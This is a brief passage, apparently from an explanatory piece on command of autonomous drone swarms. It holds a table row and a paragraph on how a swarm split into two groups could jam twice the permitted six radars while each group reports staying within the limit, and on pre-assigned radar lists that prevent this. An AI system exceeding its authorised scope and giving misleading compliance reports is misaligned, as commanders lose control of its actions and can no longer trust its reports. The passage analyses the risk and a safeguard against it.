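| The jamming spreads to new radars | No additions without a new order | Yes, if it identifies the signals correctly |

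If the order allows the swarm to jam at most six radars and the swarm splits into two groups that can't communicate, each group could jam a different six and report that it had stayed within the limit. The commander could avoid this by giving every drone its own list of permitted radars before launch, with no more than six radars across all the lists. The swarm would then be less able to reorganise after losses, because a surviving drone couldn't take over a radar that wasn't on its list.
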